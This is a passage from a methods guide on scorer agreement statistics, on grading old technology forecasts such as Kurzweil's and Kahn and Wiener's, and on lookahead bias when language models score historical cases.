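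Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that scorers don't guess at random. They may both say no for most projects because they can see that most suppliers are sound, and kappa treats that agreement as chance. But if the item is meant to find the few suppliers in danger, the low kappa is a useful warning, because the scorers agreed on only one of the six projects that either flagged.

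It helps to report agreement separately for each answer. If both scorers say yes for *a* projects and no for *d*, and they split on *s*, then

agreement on yes = 2*a* / (2*a* + *s*)

agreement on no = 2*d* / (2*d* + *s*)

For the supplier item these are 2/7 (29%) and 68/73 (93%). For the vets they were 94% for eyes that passed and 22% for eyes that failed. The two figures together show where the scorers disagree, which a single number can't do.

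Some alternatives to kappa give much higher values for the same answers. One, called PABAK, is 2pₒ − 1, which in effect assumes that chance agreement is always 50%. It gives 0.75 for the supplier item. Another, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.85. So the agency could truthfully report 0.22, 0.75 or 0.85. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn that researchers who want to defend a scoring method can look for the coefficient that makes it look good. The analysts should therefore name their statistic in the frozen plan.

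### Scores with more than two levels

Each item in the agency's rubric has three levels. Ordinary kappa counts a 0 against a 2 as no worse than a 0 against a 1. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, usually by squaring the difference. Suppose two scorers give these points for untried technology:

| | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| A: 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
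| A: 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The scorers differ by one point on twelve projects and by two points on two, so the squared differences total 12 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 20. If they had assigned the same numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s at random, the expected total would be 50.2. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 20/50.2, or 0.60, while ordinary kappa is 0.47. The weighted figure is higher because most of the disagreements are small.

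For total scores from 0 to 10, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = V(projects) / [V(projects) + V(strictness) + V(other)]

V(strictness) is the variance in how strict the scorers are overall, and V(other) covers everything else that makes them differ, including carelessness. Suppose the three variances are 2.4, 0.4 and 1.2. They add up to 4, so the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the ICC is 2.4/4 = 0.60.

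This version measures agreement on the exact score. A second version measures consistency and ignores differences in strictness, which gives 2.4/3.6 = 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) point out in *Intraclass correlation* that a gap between the two values is a sign that some scorers are systematically stricter than others. If the same people score every project, consistency is enough for the AUC, because a strict scorer lowers every project's score equally and the ranking stays the same. If different people score different projects, or the board acts on a fixed cut-off, the analysts need the agreement version.

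Anyone reporting an ICC also has to decide whether it describes the reliability of one scorer or of an average of several. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) advises choosing whichever matches how scores will be produced in practice. If each project office will have one person apply the rubric, an ICC for the average of three scorers would overstate the reliability of their scores.

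Researchers disagree about whether the ICC should apply only to the scorers who took part. Koo and Li allow this when nobody else's scores matter, whereas ten Hove and colleagues think it is rarely, if ever, appropriate. The agency wants other staff to use its rubric, so it should treat its scorers as a sample from a larger group.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these statistics. It works with any number of scorers and with missing scores, and can treat the scores as unordered categories, ranks or numbers. It is based on disagreement:

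α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 40 projects sorted into high and low, alpha is 0.51, almost the same as kappa. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people sort ten items and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095. In another example, four people rate 12 items on a scale from 1 to 5, with seven of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as numbers, so a report has to state which version of alpha it gives.

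| Statistic | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Alongside another statistic, because it includes luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Two scorers and unordered categories, including yes or no |
| Weighted kappa | Two scorers and a few ordered levels |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more scorers and numerical scores |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of scorers, any kind of scale, or missing scores |

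### What unreliable scoring costs

Random scoring errors make a rubric look less accurate than it is. This is called attenuation. If the true correlation between a score and an outcome is ρ, the expected correlation in the data is

ρ × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between score and outcome is 0.5, the score's reliability is 0.6, and there is no doubt about which projects failed. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √0.6 = 0.39. If people also disagree about what counts as a failure, so that the outcome's reliability is 0.8, it drops to 0.35.

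A weaker correlation takes more cases to detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the agency would need about 29 projects if the correlation were 0.5 but about 50 if it were 0.39.

Unreliable scoring also lowers the AUC. Suppose perfectly reliable scores would separate failures and survivors by one standard deviation, which gives an AUC of 0.76. If the reliability within each group is 0.6, the separation shrinks to √0.6, or 0.77, standard deviations, and the AUC falls to 0.71.

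The analysts could divide 0.39 by √0.6 to get back to 0.5, and some researchers report corrected figures like this. The corrected figure estimates how well the rubric would perform with perfect scorers, which no project office has, so the uncorrected figure is a better guide to how it will perform in use.

### Averaging scorers and the errors they share

Averaging several scorers reduces random error because one person's slip partly cancels another's. If a single scorer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* scorers has reliability

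*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If *r* is 0.6, averaging the scores of two scorers gives a reliability of 0.75, three gives 0.82 and five gives 0.88. Using three scorers would raise the AUC in the last example from 0.71 to 0.74, most of the way back to 0.76, and adding more would help little.

The formula assumes that scorers make their errors independently, but often they don't. If the manual is unclear about suppliers with a common owner, everyone may misread it in the same way, and averaging won't remove that error. When the errors of *k* scorers have an average correlation of *c*, the scorers are worth only

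*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*c*]

independent ones. Five scorers whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Ten are worth about 1.6, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.6, or 1.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to judgements about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Ten people counted as an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, and nine language models as only about 2.2. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model counted as between one and two independent ratings.

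Kohli needed correct answers to calculate the correlation between errors, and used the majority view of 100 people. The agency has no correct answers for its packets, so it can't tell from the scores alone whether two people gave a project 7 because it deserved 7 or because they both made the same mistake. The best it can do is choose scorers with different backgrounds and train them separately, so that they share fewer mistakes.

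### Why agreement isn't accuracy

An agreement statistic counts anything the scorers share as a real difference between projects, even knowledge of the outcome. Suppose real differences between projects and each scorer's individual errors both have a variance of 1. Reliability is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50.

Now suppose all the scorers know how the projects ended, and they add one point to each of the 20 failures and take one point off each of the 20 survivors. If the real differences between projects are unrelated to failure, this adds a shared variance of 1, and reliability rises to (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.67. The rubric cannot predict failure, so its AUC should be 0.50, but its measured AUC is 0.84.

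Averaging five such scorers makes this worse, because their individual errors mostly cancel while their shared knowledge remains. Reliability rises to 0.91 and the AUC to 0.90. A reader who took high agreement as a sign of careful scoring would trust the most misleading version of the test.

Kowalska and colleagues likewise note that two vets can agree because they are both right or because they misread the grading guide in the same way. High agreement also can't rule out the effects of having a stake in a score, so agreement statistics can't replace blinding. In the research on violence risk tools, for example, differences in reported agreement did not explain why studies by the tools' designers got better results.

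Low agreement is more informative because it shows that at least some of the scores are wrong. It can also reveal which items need rewriting.

### What counts as good agreement

In the best-known scale for kappa, Landis and Koch (1977) label values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest that values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. Researchers who use alpha often require at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

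Some researchers find the 1977 labels too generous. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh objected to calling 0.61 "substantial" in settings such as clinical laboratories, where an error rate of 40% would be serious. McHugh's stricter scale calls 0.40 to 0.59 "weak" and 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate", so the agency's kappa of 0.50, which is moderate on the 1977 scale, is weak on McHugh's. The objection has some merit, but a kappa of 0.61 doesn't mean that 39% of the answers are wrong. For example, two scorers who each rate half the projects high and disagree on 20% of them have a kappa of 0.60.

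A more basic problem is that the same scorers can get very different values from different sets of cases. Kappa depends on how common each category is, and the ICC depends on how much the cases vary. In the earlier ICC example, the scorers' errors had a variance of 1.6 and the projects had a variance of 2.4. With the same scoring errors, the ICC would fall from 0.60 to 0.33 if the agency tested only middling projects, with a variance of 0.8, and rise to 0.80 if it picked notorious failures and celebrated successes, with a variance of 6.4. Koo and Li themselves say that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability, and that a low ICC may only mean that the cases were too similar.

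The acceptable level of agreement also depends on how the scores will be used. With an ICC of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical error in a single score is 2 × √0.4, or about 1.3 points. Errors of that size are acceptable in a backtest with enough projects, because random errors mostly lower the AUC. But a single score would be a poor basis for cancelling a project, since its margin of error is about 2.5 points either way on a ten-point scale.

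Judgements about how well people did their jobs can be especially unreliable. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), pairs of geriatricians and nurse practitioners reviewed the records of 180 frail older patients. Five of the measures of how the patients fared had a reliability above 0.40, but none of those of how well staff had managed their care did. The reviewers had trouble telling good management from bad, some were stricter than others, and doctors and nurses differed systematically. The agency should expect similar trouble with any item about the quality of a project's management. If one scorer has a reliability of 0.40 on such an item, it would take five scorers to reach 0.75, even if their errors were independent.

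### A procedure for double scoring

1. After practising on projects outside the test, the scorers discuss their disagreements and the builders clarify the manual, which the analysts then freeze.
2. The scorers work alone, as in the blinded run, and discuss nothing until all their scores are in.
3. At least two people score every project, or a randomly chosen share that the plan states in advance.
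4. The statistician calculates agreement from these original scores, for each item and for the total.
5. An adjudicator who doesn't know the outcomes settles any large disagreement, for example a difference of 2 points on an item. For smaller ones, the statistician takes the average.
6. The analysts report the agreement statistics with confidence intervals, and publish the original scores next to the final ones.

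Scorers have to record their scores before discussing them, because the more confident scorer may persuade the other, and the two scores then no longer count as separate evidence. The two scorers would agree more with each other, but not necessarily with a third person who took no part in the discussion.

Many researchers double-score only about a fifth of their cases. In *Using Motivational Interviewing to reduce threats in conversations about environmental behavior*, for instance, two observers trained on graded exercises and practice recordings, then both coded a random 13 conversations (19%). The ICC was between 0.51 and 0.91 for every behaviour except one, which had an ICC of 0.36 that an overall average would have hidden.

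A fifth can be too few to double-score when the whole set is small. In *The Mirroring Dance*, a study of dance therapy, two people scored 13 videos of one participant. The ICC was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.32 to 0.94, which is poor to excellent on Koo and Li's scale. If the agency double-scored only eight of its 40 projects and found an ICC of 0.60, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. Double-scoring all 40 would narrow it to roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Kappa is no more precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.77 for the first example in this section and −0.24 to 0.68 for the rare supplier problem.

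The adjudicator needs blinding as much as the scorers do, because the disputed projects are the ones where the documents leave most room for judgement. Suppose the high and low ratings in the first example are unrelated to failure, so that half the projects in each cell of the table failed. An adjudicator who knows the outcomes then rates the five failures among the ten disputed projects high and the five survivors low. In total, 12 of the 20 failures and 7 of the 20 survivors now have a high rating, and the AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.63. Kappa is still 0.50, because it is calculated from the original scores.

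The adjudicator also shouldn't know who gave which score, especially if one scorer is senior or helped build the rubric. Publishing the original scores lets anyone recalculate the AUC for each scorer and for the simple average. If only the adjudicated scores give a good result, the analysts should have a second blinded adjudicator settle the same disputes.

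## Grading old forecasts

Some backtests use forecasts published before the outcome. A book printed in 1999 can't contain anything learned in 2009, but the people who grade it today know what happened. That knowledge can affect which sentences they count as predictions, how they read vague words, whether they judge a prediction correct, and how difficult they think it was to make.

### Four gradings of one book

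The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for that year, up from 108 in an earlier count, and graded them himself. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong split the book's predictions into 172 statements and had two groups of volunteers grade them.

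| Grader | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 | 94% | – | – |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% undecided |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% undecided |

People split the same text into different numbers of statements, which can change the result. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives one hit out of two. A grader who treats them as a single prediction would probably count one miss.

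Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for himself and the volunteers' score. Armstrong's instructions, printed in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, allowed every prediction until 2011 to come true. Kurzweil counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two. Without those 12, his score would still be 78%.

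Much of the gap probably comes from wording. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct partly because people carried phones in their pockets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and noted that many devices contain more than one computer.

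Some of his readings are easier to defend. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting phones, cameras and music players as computers. The original passage gives this broad definition some support, because it describes devices that make phone calls and give directions.

Armstrong told his volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. He warned that "Two mighty towers will fall" now seems to describe the attacks of 11 September 2001, although it would have fitted many other events. The rule is sensible, but it requires people to set aside what they know, which rarely works well in experiments on hindsight.

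Kurzweil had an obvious stake in the result, like the designers who tested their own risk tools. The outside volunteers weren't a perfect standard either, since their two groups differed by 12 percentage points on almost the same statements. The Youtopia group could choose which statements to grade and received only five of the seven instructions, which may explain some of that difference. Commenters on Armstrong's results pointed out that volunteers may not have known about the newest products, which would make their grades too harsh.

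In 2020 Armstrong organised another grading, this time of the book's predictions for 2019, in which 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that 52% of the predictions were flatly false, and that false or weakly false ones outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

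The volunteers agreed only moderately. The standard deviation of a statement's grades, on the five-point scale, averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if all the volunteers agreed and 1.4 if all five grades were equally common. They agreed completely on five statements, all of them false, such as one that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. They disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". One volunteer asked on the instructions page, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, what a statement about employees' learning meant.

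### Panels of experts

Experts are less likely than volunteers to miss a new product, but they still have to interpret the forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel grade the whole list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), so nobody could choose in hindsight which forecasts to grade. Fewer than half passed.

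Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that eight experts, working separately, differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

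Their scale also mixed accuracy with difficulty. A 1 meant a "truly remarkable" prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, and a 3 one that hadn't happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. Suppose four experts think a forecast came true and four give it a 3. It passes with an average of 2 if the first four call it remarkable, but fails with 2.5 if they call it good. The experts made these judgments more than 30 years after the forecasts, when they knew the outcomes.

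Kott and Perconti (2018), both at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more freedom to shape the statements in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from 1990s sources, including a novel. They left out vague statements, which graders would argue about, and any that they couldn't check without secret information. They also combined similar statements and removed caveats, so "It is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Removing caveats makes a forecaster look bolder and easier to prove wrong.

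Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, at least four for each statement, and could give partial credit. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled the grade, usually following the majority but giving extra weight to the experts they considered most knowledgeable. Kott and Perconti describe the agreement between experts as high but give no figure for it.

They then report three measures of accuracy. The average grade was 0.76, and 81% of statements earned at least half credit. The third measure, 89%, counts any forecast that pointed to a promising and active area of research, even if the technology didn't exist yet. Kott and Perconti judged this themselves. The standard is very generous, since research can look promising for decades without producing the technology.

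### How the rules change the result

Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with the 14% success rate that an earlier study reported for forecasts more than ten years ahead. That study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy.

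The two success rates are based on different rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon of the predicted date. For a 1996 forecast about 2020, that means between about 2013 and 2027. If the technology arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail under this rule, but Kott and Perconti would score it as entirely true because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020.

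Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, used the 30% rule again in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a study that Muehlhauser commissioned. The study has some of the best safeguards in this literature. Open Philanthropy chose the documents, and analysts extracted 769 forecasts before they looked up any outcomes. A written dictionary fixed the meaning of common vague terms. The analysts looked for two independent sources for each outcome, and a senior analyst checked the work. This check is useful, but it doesn't measure agreement between independent graders because the senior analyst saw the original verdicts.

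Of the 435 forecasts that the team could verify, 152 (35%) succeeded. Another 326 seemed specific enough to grade, but the team lacked the time or information to settle them. If all of those had failed, the success rate would be 20%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 63%.

Mullins also recorded how much interpretation each verdict needed, and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. Some forecasts seemed to predict things that already existed. A 1964 report predicted a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. The researchers assumed they were probably misreading the forecast. This charitable assumption may have been right, but it shows how knowing the facts can change how people read a text.

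### Judging difficulty afterwards

A high success rate means little if the predictions were obvious. Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and to rate each one's difficulty. He chose writers famous for their fiction to avoid selecting people famous for being right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction with software and by hand, and contractors helped score the predictions it found.

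The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Leaving out ambiguous predictions affects Asimov's result the most. His share of correct predictions would be 35% if the ambiguous ones all counted as wrong and 56% if they all counted as right. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

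The difficulty ratings are harder to trust. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on the rest, although difficult predictions should come true less often. The scorers knew which predictions had come true, and the label for the highest rating, "prescient", implies a correct prediction, which may have led them to rate correct predictions as more difficult. Hindsight can also make correct predictions look obvious. Heinlein did worse on difficult predictions, as expected, and the numbers are small, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Karnofsky disagreed with a change that lowered the rating of one of Clarke's correct predictions from difficult to moderate.

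Unfamiliar language can also mislead graders. Gavin Leech, who worked on the study, often smirked at a claim before realising that it had come true under a different name. He blames the "aura of preposterousness" around the 1950s. A hurried grader might have marked those claims false.

Finding the predictions is also a matter of judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used language models to repeat part of Arb's work on one Asimov article. One model found 6 to 17 predictions, depending on the run, and a newer one found 12 to 17. In a typical run, ten predictions matched Arb's and seven of those received the same score. That may overstate the agreement, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's.

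### What the forecasts have to beat

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that would show how far ahead people can forecast, and found most of them hard to learn from. Vague wording was one reason, but even precise forecasts can be difficult to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but the two available sources gave different figures, and one of them counted people only from age 15. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, often had little incentive to be accurate, and seldom answered the same questions as one another.

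Most studies also lack a baseline, a simple forecast to compare with the results. Mullins found that every forecasting method had a higher success rate than random guessing, but Muehlhauser didn't find the model of guessing convincing. A random guess is easy to define for a question with three fixed answers, where it has a one in three chance of being right, but hard to define for a forecast about the year 2000.

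The grade for Kahn and Wiener's list depends heavily on the baseline. About 45 of their 100 innovations came true. Someone who predicted that none would happen would have been right about 55 times, so the list fails against that baseline. But if a hypothetical 1967 poll of scientists had given each innovation a 20% chance, only about 20 would have been expected to come true, and Kahn and Wiener would have picked remarkably well.

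They could have picked well and still been overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean they expected about that share to come true. If we read each forecast as a probability of 0.9, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. The invented poll would have scored 0.31, and answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. If they meant something closer to an even chance, they would have beaten the poll.

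Karnofsky similarly thinks past futurists often got 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but stated them too confidently. That seems a fair reading of the results, but whether 40–50% is good depends on how hard the predictions were, which nobody measured at the time. Karnofsky admits he has no clear benchmark. He also had a stake in the answer, because he was defending long-range forecasts about AI.

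### Forecasts about AI with the terms set in advance

Forecasters can prevent some of these disputes by fixing the terms when they make a prediction. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, extending to 2050. He began grading them annually a year later in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He can't quietly drop a prediction or change its date, but he still decides whether each prediction has come true.

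A bet is a stronger safeguard because the two sides want opposite results. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. They negotiated detailed rules for the test. Kurzweil has since said that if a computer failed in 2029 and passed in 2033, Kapor would win the bet, but his own vision would still be "essentially correct". Without the agreed rules, he could have graded the prediction the way he graded his 1999 predictions that came true late.

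### A procedure for old texts

Graders can have one group of people interpret the forecasts in a decades-old book and another group check the facts, even though it is too late to negotiate grading rules.

1. One team chooses the documents by a written rule. Two people separately list every statement about the future before anyone looks up an outcome, keeping the original caveats and any vague statements.
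2. A second team writes resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether each statement came true. They use only the original text and other sources from its time. For the prediction about keyboards, they would have to decide whether a camera counts as a portable computer and whether "most" refers to models or to units sold.
3. A third team looks up the facts that the criteria call for, without seeing the forecasts. They might be asked what share of the portable devices sold in 2009 had keyboards.
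4. Two graders separately apply the criteria to the facts. They report their agreement and the number of statements that they couldn't settle.
5. Somebody compares the results with a baseline from the time, such as an old poll, a continued trend or a forecast of no change. People who haven't seen the grades choose the baseline.

Using old sources can't fully blind the criteria writers, because they will still know about smartphones. An editor can help by reversing a random half of the statements. Some writers would then define the terms for "most portable computers have keyboards" and others for the opposite claim. None of them would know which claim Kurzweil made, so they couldn't deliberately favour him. If the two groups define "portable computer" differently, the statement is probably too vague to grade.

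Vague statements should stay in the published list even when nobody can grade them. *Futurist predictions*, a separate review by Luu, gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3% but found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. If a report gives only the percentage correct, a forecaster can raise that percentage by wording risky predictions so vaguely that graders leave them out.

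## Language models that have read about the outcome

A language model could score the agency's 40 packets in minutes, and it has no career stake in the rubric. But a model released in 2026 was trained on text written long after 2018, which may include inquiry reports and newspaper stories about the agency's failures. Its scores can therefore depend on the outcomes even if every packet is clean.

### How later accounts get into a score

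A language model learns by predicting the next word in text that includes both the first reports of an event and later articles about what followed, so it learns to associate the two. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give an extreme example. In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The researchers gave Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest shows this model the loan announcement and it answers "good news", the answer may come from its memory of the price rise rather than from the announcement.

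Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave an early demonstration of this bias in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*. They gave Llama 2 1,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with investors, from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available by the date of the call. "COVID-19", a term that did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0%, compared with 2.2% when they used calls from 2018 and asked about 2019.

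Sarkar and Vafa also gave Llama 2 the names and biographies of the two main candidates in elections to the US House of Representatives. It picked the winner 70–80% of the time even when the margin was 2% or less. Economists usually treat such close races as unpredictable, so Sarkar and Vafa attribute the accuracy to knowledge from after the elections.

These tests can show that later knowledge affected some answers, but they can't rule it out for the rest. A model might rate a company's supply chain as risky because of what happened in 2020, without mentioning the pandemic. It could also give one of the agency's projects 2 points for depending on a supplier that went bankrupt in 2021, and justify the score using only the 2018 documents.

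### Why a stated cutoff is not a guarantee

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, but a model can know about later events, even though researchers often assume it doesn't. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish the date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to help anyone design a fair test. The date may cover only the main training text. Llama 2's main text ended in September 2022, but its tuning data ran to July 2023. The real cutoff can also differ between topics and sources, so *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) treats the published date only as a practical approximation.

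Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This suggests that its training data ran past the stated cutoff, but the date could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

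Developers can also give a model later facts in its system prompt, the instructions it receives with every conversation. Claude's system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Telling a model to use only information available at the time helps somewhat. Sarkar and Vafa found that "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of Llama 2's answers when the prompt limited it to information available by the date of the call, and in 12.2% when they removed that sentence.

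Telling a model to ignore events after a certain date works better for direct facts than for the indirect effects of those events. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models with an earlier cutoff date in their instructions. The models switched to the answer that was correct at that date for about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who was president, but for only 19.2% of questions about the indirect effects of a later event. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later.

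Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the instruction on forecasts. They gave nine models about 200 questions settled before any of the models' stated cutoffs and about 275 settled after all of them, and told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in performance between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because elections receive so much coverage.

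The older questions might simply have been easier. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did clearly better than GPT-5.1 on these questions, although it did slightly worse on questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen in training. This is good evidence that memory contributed to the gap, though it comes from only two models.

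Reading a model's explanation is a poor way to check whether its forecast relied on knowledge of later events. More than 98% of the written reasoning in the study did not mention later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of them.

The two studies seem to disagree about models trained to reason at length. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, these models did much better on the indirect questions, but Li and colleagues found that they had larger gaps. A model can do well in the first study by working out what someone in 2018 would have said, even if it still knows what happened. The second study measures whether that knowledge affects the model's probabilities, and a scorer in a backtest has to pass this kind of test.

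*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reviews another benchmark, ExAnte, in which no wording of the instructions consistently prevented leaks. The agency should still tell the model to use only the packet, but it can't rely on that instruction.

### Searching the web as of a past date

Many forecasting systems also let a model search the web, using a date filter to exclude later pages. Paleka and colleagues describe three ways this can fail:

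- **Later edits:** a page keeps its original date after someone updates it, or gains a new sidebar or comments.
- **Wrong dates:** a search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.
- **Ranking:** the search engine orders old pages using what it has learned since. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although few people would have made that connection before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute.

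*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leaks occur. The researchers took settled questions from Metaculus, searched for pages from before each question opened, and had a language model grade about 100 pages per question.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
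| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

A forecaster that reads only five pages would meet fewer leaks than these rates suggest. The grading was also imperfect. The model's grades matched people's on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Even so, the rates are too high to rely on a date filter alone. When a model forecast from the leaked pages, its Brier score (lower is better) was less than half its score with clean pages.

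Leaks were more common for older questions, probably because people had had longer to update the pages. For questions from 2021, about 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but included Finland's joining NATO in 2023. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, another page gave a timeline of conflict between the two countries up to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a model could infer the answer.

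A second filter can remove most of the obvious leaks. In *OracleProto*, a separate model checks each search result for later information before it reaches the forecaster. The checker isn't given the question, so it can't favour results that point to the right answer. An audit found leaks in 1.37% of the results that remained. But the filter can't undo a search ranking shaped by later events, and it can remove useful evidence. Paleka and colleagues note that some removed pages may have been misleading before someone corrected them, so the test leaves out pages that a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with.

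A model that searches a collection of pages stored before the outcome won't see later edits. *LEAP* (2026) reports that an audit of such stored evidence found no leaks, but the audit relied partly on page dates, which can be wrong. For the agency, the simplest solution is to give the model the packet and no web access.

### Hiding the identity of the case

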